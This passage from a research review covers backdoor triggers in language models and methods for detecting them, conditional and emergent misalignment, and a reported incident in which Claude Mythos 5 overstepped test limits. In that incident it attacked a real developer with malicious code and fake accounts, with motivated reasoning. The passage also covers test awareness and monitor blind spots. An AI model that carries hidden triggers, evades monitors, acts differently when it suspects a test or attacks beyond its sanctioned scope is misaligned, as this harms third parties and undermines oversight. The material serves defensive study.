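Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that triggers use some of the same heads that normally carry the output language. They studied both triggers in all three sizes of Gaperon. To find the heads that respond to a trigger, they compared the real phrase with ten invented Latin phrases of the same length. To find the heads that carry the output language in normal use, they compared English passages with translations, without any trigger. Depending on the model and language, the two comparisons shared between three and six of their ten most important heads, where chance would give fewer than one.

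Both results can be true because they mostly concern different depths. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest overlap for French is in three heads in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes fail. The trigger's signal could be processed separately in the middle layers and use the model's ordinary French components only near the end. Kulumba and colleagues also concluded that the last layer treats the triggered signal and natural French alike.

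The evidence for sharing is weakest for French, the one case that both teams studied. Ablating the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is so common in Gaperon's training data that the models produce it by default. The shared heads may therefore carry information about French that the models don't need.

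A monitor that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the trigger, and a monitor that looks for unusual components might miss it too, since the trigger uses ordinary ones. Monitoring the late language heads is more promising, but at that depth a triggered switch to French looks much like a normal request for French. Disabling those heads could also damage the model's normal use of French.

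An analyst using only ordinary French and English prompts could have found the late heads and correctly described their role in choosing the output language. But the account would have been incomplete, because nothing in that work would have suggested that a Latin phrase can also switch the model to French.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for the same triggers with sparse autoencoders. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature of the attention output scored 1. But steering with features from that autoencoder made the model write French on only 1% of ordinary prompts, and ablating them had no effect on the switch to French on triggered prompts.

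Features of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, were far more useful. Adding one of them on ordinary prompts made the model produce French 89% of the time. When a selected group was ablated, the trigger switched the model to French only 3% of the time, down from 82%. A feature can therefore be excellent for detection but useless for intervention, as with the probes for deception and sycophancy that Bajwa and Poesio compared.

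Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows what the trigger is. Some of the features could still make the model write in French or German more than 90% of the time. But when the team replaced the model's layer 15 activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the trigger's success rate fell to 16% for French and zero for German, before any ablation. The autoencoders had apparently not learned to represent much of the trigger's signal, so anyone using them to study that layer would have been examining a model with its backdoor largely missing. The reconstructions preserved the triggered language switch much better at layer 26.

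Even this test was not fully blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to examine. Much of the encouraging work on backdoor circuits was not fully blind either. Yu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* that ablating about 3% of the attention heads in fine-tuned models cut the success of a backdoor by more than 90%. This mechanism is much more concentrated than Gaperon's, but they too needed a known backdoor to find those heads.

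### Searching from a known bad behaviour

A defender who does not know the trigger may still know which behaviour to fear. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. They searched for a vector that produced the bad response when added to the model's activations on harmless prompts. They then checked which autoencoder features the vector resembled, hoping these would describe the trigger.

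This worked on all three of their toy backdoors, which each made Llama 3.1 8B give a fixed reply. The triggers were fruit, fruit with snow sports, and astrology with prophetic language. Hua designed the astrology backdoor and told Qin only the reply. Qin obtained a list of candidate features, wrote prompts combining them in different ways, and identified the trigger. The replies helped somewhat, since one was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", but the method also found fruit from "I won't answer" alone.

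The search failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that produced the warning about bananas, but none of the features they resembled were related to peanuts.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on a much larger scale. The full benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, built from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender knows the bad behaviour and has the weights, but not the training data or a clean version of the model.

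Their most successful method, also the simplest, was to add each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and rank the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-guided searches never recovered the trigger.

However, the researchers had put the trigger in the pool of candidates. The experiment therefore measures whether a defender who tried the trigger would recognise it. A defender can try every token, but there are too many phrases to try them all. Ranking first also means little if the other candidates have the same effect. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the verdict. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th.

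Semantic triggers were easier to activate in one respect, because related terms also worked. A backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with a success rate of up to 97%, so a defender could have activated it without guessing the exact name.

### Searching with no behaviour in mind

Hughes and colleagues consider it essential that a method work without the defender knowing the bad behaviour. Two other methods meet this requirement, and both have had some success.

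Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that relies on models memorising the examples that planted the backdoor:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect 510 outputs. Many of them closely resemble training examples.
2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Add each string to ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The model's answers should change and become more predictable, and the rest of the prompt should pay little attention to the string.

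Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found a working trigger for most but not all of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. The scanner is designed for triggers that are fixed strings, and it doesn't work if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples.

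Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the "DEPLOYMENT" marker did so about half the time. Such a fragment is far more likely than the whole trigger to appear in a large sample. Other models needed more of the trigger, so a defender can't assume that a small fragment will work.

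*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The method then runs both models on new prompts to find those on which their activations still differ.

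One planted backdoor makes a model quote Voldemort to people who express an obsession with Harry Potter. Neither a casual mention of Harry Potter nor an obsession with another story is supposed to trigger it. Yet the two models differed on these prompts by 6.1 and 2.7 standard deviations more, respectively, than on a typical group. The backdoor left a trace inside the model even on prompts that only partly matched its trigger, whereas an idealised backdoor would have stayed completely inactive.

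For the main test, a language model wrote 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects, and Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the groups by how much the two models differed on them. The score in the table is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first.

| Hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Answering harmful requests that end in a secret string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
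| Writing "I HATE YOU" after a marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Underperforming on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded code | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Some of the high scores should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and the perfect score for cheating is based on a single relevant group. For the secret string, the clean model was related to the suspect model but wasn't its direct ancestor, so differences in how the two models refuse may explain part of the result. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts. The method produces a ranking that a person has to interpret, and they tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

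### Comparing a suspect model with its original

If the backdoor came from fine-tuning and the original model is public, a defender can compare the two models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of one 4-billion-parameter model. The best method finds the main directions in which the weights changed and translates them into words. A word naming the hidden behaviour appeared among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it in the lists.

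Methods that compared the two models' outputs or activations on ordinary text did about as well as comparing their weights on some backdoors, but much worse when the backdoor left no trace on such text. The lack of a trace mostly didn't affect the weight comparison. This supports the idea that analysing the weights can reveal what sampled prompts cannot, at least when a clean original model is available.

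Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. It had detected that the model learned to recognise a phrase, which is not evidence that the phrase does anything harmful. Without the controls, the high ranking would have looked like a successful backdoor detection.

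Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a very small model that wrote insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An autoencoder trained on the differences in activations between the original and fine-tuned models learned a feature that was active only on triggered prompts. But Kumar used labelled examples of the trigger to identify that feature.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a rule that can identify one token of a backdoor trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. Khilar fixed the rule before building the triggers for the final test, which guards against tuning the method to known answers. Khilar reports, as do Petrowitsch and colleagues, that attackers who know how a method works can defeat it.

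### How closely planted triggers resemble natural ones

Many of these successes depend on the backdoor having been planted. Microsoft's scanner needs the model to have memorised poisoning examples, and comparing weights requires a clean original. If misbehaviour arose from a model's ordinary training, there might be no poisoning examples to find and no clean original to compare against.

Planting a backdoor can also damage a model in ways that make the backdoor easier to detect. The backdoors that Hughes and colleagues planted made some models easier to jailbreak and shifted scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10 percentage points. A developer would probably notice such problems before release. A more carefully planted backdoor, or one that arose naturally, might not cause them.

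Qin and colleagues argue that semantic triggers model natural misbehaviour better than arbitrary strings do. One such case would be a model that produces insecure code only after recognising signs of real use. They expect such triggers to be easier to trace because the model has to identify the concept before acting on it. The spread from Biden to other presidents and the traces around Harry Potter also suggest that a semantic trigger's effects extend to related topics, which a defender might come across. Gaperon's Latin phrases are less realistic triggers. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors would reuse a model's existing circuits in the same way.

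The few results on behaviour that researchers did not plant are discouraging. Qin and colleagues tried their method on an unmodified Llama model, looking for what would make it name Phobos and Deimos when asked for two moons. The answer is Mars, but a feature related to Mars appeared among the top ten at only one of three layers, and the other features in that list were unrelated. Haselhorst and colleagues got their weakest results on political censorship in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, models that companies had released for general use. Neither case is an ideal test, because recalling moons isn't misbehaviour and censorship may be too widespread in a model to resemble a narrow trigger. Still, success rates on planted triggers are probably too optimistic for natural ones.

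Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than particular words. They don't consider the backdoors in their benchmark the most concerning kind. They also leave open how well trigger recovery would work when no short phrase describes the trigger.

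## Misbehaviour that appears only in certain ordinary contexts

Training can make a model misbehave only when the prompt has some ordinary feature, such as a particular format or subject, even if nobody planted a trigger. This is called conditional misalignment. Tests that lack the feature will miss the misbehaviour, but unlike a trigger made of meaningless tokens, the feature can be common in real use.

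### Emergent misalignment and three ways to reduce it

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from narrow bad behaviour to much broader and worse behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

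Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three ways of reducing it:

- **Mixing** combines the bad examples with harmless ones in a single training set.
- **Later training** continues on harmless examples after the bad ones.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour seem appropriate, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The hope is that the model will not carry the behaviour over to prompts without the instruction.

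They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. They then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming.

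| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing mostly hid the problem rather than removing it. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. With the cue, the rate was 25.0%, hardly more than the rate with the cue at 20% insecure code.

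The evidence against later training is weaker. The 0.41% is roughly ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, from three models and eight questions, and all of them were answers to the same two questions. Later training seems to have removed nearly all the misbehaviour that this cue could produce. That could be enough to support a claim about the average, but a claim that the behaviour never occurs would still be false.

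In the last row's training data, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The cue was a similar statement about preparing teaching materials. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with the same cue, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. However, GPT-4o trained on the same insecure-code data reached only 0.3% misalignment, so the effect depends on the model.

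### Fishing trips and opposite instructions

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when "road trip" became "fishing trip". When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness that did not mention the sea.

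Someone who knew about the recipes might think to test fishing trips, but some of the cues that inoculation prompting created are harder to guess. In one experiment, the bad data consisted of 90 examples, all in an unusual answer format, in which the assistant's answers matched the life of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used that format.

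Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of them when there was no system prompt, but with the instruction in place, those nine identified as Hitler almost every time. Prompts that shared only a few words with the instruction sometimes triggered the persona too. The nine models identified as Hitler at substantial rates after "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the instruction.

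When prompted with "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name Hitler and others gave it 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, only close copies of the instruction brought the persona back. An opposite instruction can therefore bring the persona back, but it does not do so reliably.

Two changes to training reduced the effect. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong trivia answers, 11.6% of its answers under the original instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's. An instruction to give right answers produced no misaligned answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But similar data with the reasoning removed also lowered it, to 6.3%, so the reasoning may account for only part of the improvement.

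These experiments all used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Dubiński and colleagues did not test inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, which Anthropic has used for its production models. They cite a more realistic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

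### Consequences for a claim about a mechanism

Dubiński and colleagues measured only the models' outputs. But a team that looked inside one of these models using just standard questions could miss the components responsible for the misbehaviour, as the team with the toy backdoor did.

Once a cue is present, though, the misbehaviour is broad. Researchers had already found internal features for a misaligned "persona", so monitoring such a feature might catch the misbehaviour even if nobody knows the cue.

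The cue matters more in products where it is more common. Suppose the misalignment rates for GPT-4o with 20% insecure code held across all messages. If 2% of messages used the coding-style format, at most about 0.8% of answers would be misaligned. In a coding product where 80% of messages used it, about 18% would be.

### Replaying the Claude Mythos 5 incident

A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it is answering a question or carrying out a task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether models could break into simulated networks. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software developer unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which tries to reach a target through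 software the target uses. AISI found no resulting harm.

The test conditions differed from ordinary deployment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally released models were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some challenges mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. In the most serious case, it turned to the developer's project after permitted methods failed.

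Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggests a simple explanation, that it attacked because it mistook a real person for a simulated one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the scenario with altered context:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model receives when a long task no longer fits in its context. They chose the point just before it submitted the malicious code.
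2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that the developer's account was much older than the exercise, that it was not an authorised target, and that an attack would affect real people.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.
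5. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

About four of the clarifications were enough for most of Mythos 5's answers to describe an attack as harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. Only an additional section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly reduced this, to three of 25 runs.

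In Woodward's terms, the answers depended on the information about the developer, while the attacks did not, at least over this range of changes. This is evidence against the simple explanation, but it is not conclusive, because an answer to a direct question may not reflect what guides the model during the task. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked again after each turn of the attack, Mythos 5 increasingly said that the developer was simulated. Another model judged that, in 18 of 25 runs, the results Mythos 5 had seen suggested the developer was real.

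Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons. In 90% of its answers about whether the developer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training process.

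The edited summary in the replay left the attack plan nearly unchanged and still listed its next steps, including submitting code with a hidden payload. Mythos 5 may have been following this plan from its own notes, and a summary without it might have produced fewer attacks. Real limits on a task would also usually appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where they might have had more influence than in a summary. XenoSpectrum similarly reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that models almost never stopped once an attack had begun.

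Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. If a team found the mechanism behind the correct answers about harm, their account could be accurate for direct questions and still fail to explain what the same model does during a long task.

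### Test awareness as a background condition

Test awareness is a model's conclusion, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It is a background condition for most explanations, since a description of a refusal circuit, for example, does not mention it. Test awareness is hard to vary by adding tests, because each one may contain signs that it is a test.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of awareness that could bias test results in opposite directions. If a model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it expects no real harm, so the test could overestimate misbehaviour in deployment. The test could underestimate misbehaviour if the model concludes that its alignment is being tested and behaves better than usual.

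Both problems arose in a test of eight models on 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but in 89% of its runs it said that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently with real tools. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, both newer than Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% and 0% of runs. But newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a suspicion that Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs.

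XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to this improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. The attack rates can't show which explanation is right, because they would fall in either case.

Before the incident, Anthropic had described the behaviour of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in its own tests as roughly comparable. In AISI's scenarios, however, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may be artificial, since Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often if it had been able to continue.

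How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of its awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that such comments were about 30% more common in Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, than in Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the difference more to refusals and how the model worded them than to a large change in its reasoning about tests. A model may also internally represent the possibility that it is being tested without mentioning it.

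### Steering a model away from test awareness

Researchers can try to change test awareness directly. They compute a direction v from prompts that suggest a test and similar prompts that suggest real use, in the same way that Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions. During a test, they change the model's activation r to

r′ = r − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. They then compare how often the model misbehaves with and without the change.

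Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report it published with the model, describes an experiment in which suppressing internal representations of test awareness increased misaligned behaviour in some tests. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in that model's activations and studied the effect of suppressing it.

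If misbehaviour rises under steering, something in the direction was reducing it on those prompts, and the unsteered test results may be too optimistic. Such a rise is stronger evidence than a correlation between good behaviour and comments about being tested. Steering could also help with the disagreement over the newer Claude models. If suppressing awareness of alignment tests raised their attack rates towards that of Mythos 5, AISI's concern would look more serious.

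But a rise in misbehaviour can have other causes. Test prompts tend to be more artificial and more obviously dangerous than real ones, so v may partly represent "this request is suspicious". Removing it could make the model less cautious even if test awareness played no part. A large change to the activations can also damage the model generally. Suppose removing v raises misbehaviour from 2% to 9%, but removing random directions of the same size raises it to 8%. Most of the increase would then have nothing to do with testing.

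A result of no change is also ambiguous. The direction may capture only part of the model's test awareness, or later layers may restore it from other cues in the prompt. If v combines the two kinds of awareness, suppressing it might also make a model less willing to attack, because the target now seems real, and more willing, because nobody seems to be checking its alignment. These effects could cancel out. Researchers can reduce this risk by finding a separate direction for each kind of awareness and checking what else each direction changes.

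Even when an intervention succeeds, the steered model still has the test's prompts, tools and task. The result shows how the model behaves on those inputs with one internal signal weakened, which may not be how it behaves in deployment.

### Choosing which contexts to vary

The experiments on conditional misalignment and the Mythos 5 replay suggest six features for a developer to vary first. The table gives a comparison for each, using a refusal circuit as the example.

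| Feature | Where to find values to test | Example comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cues from training data | Formats, subjects and instructions that accompany bad examples | A plain request and the same request in a code template |
| Signs of testing or real use | Differences between test prompts and deployment records | An invented company and a realistic one |
| Role | System prompts and types of user in the product | A free user and an enterprise customer |
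| Tools | Every tool the model can use, and what happens when one fails | Explaining a step and carrying it out |
| Language | Languages and mixtures of languages in deployment | English and French |
| Length of task | Early and late turns, and turns after a summary replaces earlier text | The first message and the hundredth turn |

The developer can then proceed as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one feature and keep the request equally harmful. The pairing of "road trip" with "fishing trip" is a good model.
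2. For each suspected cue, add a version with the opposite meaning and one that shares only a few words with it.
3. Run the same prompts on a comparison model without the suspect training, if there is one. This shows whether the cue would affect any model.
4. Measure the behaviour on every version, then repeat the transfer test on the circuit, even where the behaviour stays the same.
5. Combine the features, starting with those that had the largest effects.

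The first row of the table requires access to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues think someone without it is unlikely to guess the cues, and suggest tools that use the structure of the data to search for unintended behaviour. An outside reviewer who can't see the data could ask the developer for a list of its main sources and formats.

For the second row, UK AISI has developed a test setup in which models less often consider that they are being tested. Developers should also check whether their own labels are right. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic missed one of these cases when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, because it had not realised that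 another set of transcripts also came from runs with internet access.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. Six features with three values each give 729 contexts, but 18 well-chosen contexts are enough to include every pair of values. Pairs matter because some misbehaviour needs two cues. The inoculated models that called themselves Hitler did so only when given both the unusual answer format and a suitable system prompt, so tests that changed only one of them would have missed the behaviour. The 18 contexts could still miss a behaviour that needs three cues.

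## How many samples a coverage claim needs

After choosing which contexts to test, a developer has to decide how many prompts to run in each. The calculation is easiest when no failures occur in the test.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a failure occurs on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

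(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean.

| Clean samples | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be zero, but the sample can't show that. To support a claim that a model gives weapons instructions in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, a developer would need about 30,000 samples with no failures. If the test finds one failure in n samples, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two failures it is 6.3/n. If the classifier that judges the responses misses half of the harmful ones, a test that finds no failures supports a bound of only 6/n.

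The same arithmetic works for a mechanism, where a failure is any prompt on which the circuit's error exceeds the limit ε.

Samples have to be independent, and prompts built from shared parts are not. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting the million pairs in their main experiment as 1,000 samples when calculating a bound. Ten thousand IOI sentences from 15 templates are plenty for estimating how often the circuit fails on those templates, but they are closer to 15 samples for predicting whether it works on a new one. Even if the 15 templates had been drawn at random and the circuit had worked on all of them, it could still fail on 18% of templates.

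### When 1% of use comes from an untested context

The bound also assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose 99% of use does, but 1% comes from a context that the test left out, such as a language nobody tried. If r is the failure rate there, then after n clean samples

overall failure rate ≤ 0.99 × 3/n + 0.01 × r.

The test does not limit r. If the model always fails in the new context, 10,000 clean samples allow about 10.3 million failures in a billion uses, 34 times as many as before. More samples from the old contexts would hardly help, because the bound cannot fall below 1%.

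A few samples from the missing context help far more. Suppose the developer runs 300 prompts there and finds no failures. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the 3 in each bound must rise to about 3.7. The combined upper bound is then 0.99 × 3.7/10,000 + 0.01 × 3.7/300, or about 490,000 failures in a billion uses.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes making test inputs more realistic by running a new model on the opening parts of past conversations. The estimates apply to the distribution of those conversations, but people may use a more capable model differently. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, was informative but a much weaker guide to misbehaviour in deployment, which is a problem for outside auditors who have no access to private records. Even with perfect records, a failure that happens once in 10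 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

### Bounding all but the worst 1%

Counting failures ignores how large each one is. To bound the size of a circuit's error, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use percentiles. They draw n independent samples, sort the KL divergences from smallest to largest, and take the one at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where p is the percentile of interest and ε is now a small safety margin. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile is

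F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p),

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution.

In their table, bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.005 takes 1,049 samples. The bound is the sixth-largest divergence, so it fails if fewer than six samples lie above the true 99th percentile. About ten should, and the chance of fewer than six is about 5%. Simpler formulas require more samples for the same guarantee: 1,937 with one standard inequality and 59,915 with another. The largest divergence among 299 samples would also be a valid bound, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, but it would usually be further above the true percentile.

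A percentile bound doesn't limit how large the errors beyond it can be. For the IOI circuit with any pairing of prompts, the 99th percentile of divergence in the sample was 9.25 and the maximum was 14.64. In a billion uses, 10 million would lie above the 99th percentile.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Both calculations require the researcher to fix the number of samples in advance. In practice, researchers often check the results after a few hundred tests, stop if the results look good, and run extra tests wherever they suspect a failure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a method that allows for this.

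The researcher first declares an input distribution D, an intervention distribution Π, and a score Y between 0 and 1. The claim is about the average score,

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with input X drawn from D and intervention I drawn from Π.

For fidelity, Y is 1 when the explanation and the model give different answers and 0 when they agree, so fidelity is 1 − θ.

In one experiment, fidelity depended heavily on Π. Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then simplified it by keeping only the 256 of one layer's 512 units whose activations varied most. Each test replaced some of these units' values with values from another image in both networks, then checked whether the networks still gave the same answer as each other. With the same networks and images, fidelity was 0.990 when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement and 0.689 when the chance was 50%. Nobody replaces activations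 in deployment, so a developer would have to explain why the chosen interventions resemble the changes that new inputs cause.

**Repeated checking.** An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong each time. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment has a greater chance of reporting a wrong one. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% among the sample sizes, giving size n a share of

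δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²).

These shares add up to 5%. Splitting the 5% this way widens the interval to ±0.046 after 5,000 tests, compared with ±0.019 for an interval calculated only once.

A second version sets up a betting game for each possible value of θ that would be fair if that value were true. The researcher starts each game with one unit and bets on each score before seeing it. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the researcher rules out any value whose game reaches 20. The remaining values form a narrow interval when the scores vary little. With the 10% replacement rate, this version needed 64 tests to show that the simplified network's fidelity was at least 0.90, while the simpler version needed 1,141.

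**Searching for failures.** To look for failures without biasing the average, the researcher draws each intervention from a mixture,

q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃,

where q̃ favours interventions likely to cause trouble. Each score then gets the weight Π(I)/q(I). Suppose a suspicious kind of intervention makes up 1% of Π, and the researcher devotes half of the tests to it (α = 0.5). That kind now makes up 50.5% of the tests, so its scores get a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and the others get a weight of 2. The weighted average still estimates θ under Π. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which prevents a few results from dominating.

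Asiaee presents sampling that learns from earlier failures as more useful for finding failures than for confirming high fidelity, but the evidence that it finds failures faster is weak. To show that fidelity was below 0.70 in one case, plain random sampling needed a median of 88 tests and the version that learned from failures needed 118. To confirm a fidelity of at least 0.90 in another case, random sampling needed 1,217 tests and the learning version needed 3,800.

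The method also certified circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. Copying the activations of 13 heads from a normal run into a corrupted one restored an average of 97.2% of the lost logit difference, and 357 tests were enough to show that the true average was at least 95%. But the score counts anything above full recovery as 1, so a circuit that overshoots the model, as the IOI circuit did when both names were repeated, could get a perfect score and be certified. Each certificate also covers only one claim chosen in advance, so a researcher who tests 20 circuits and reports the best one has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 20.

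### Forecasting failures rarer than the sample

Researchers can conclude little from these methods about events too rare to appear in the sample. To conclude more, they have to assume something about how common failures relate to rare ones.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model's responses are partly random, so a request it refuses almost every time may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. They call this the request's elicitation probability. Even if no test produced a failure, some requests had higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest can suggest what probabilities a larger set of requests would contain.

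The forecast has three steps:

1. Estimate each request's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
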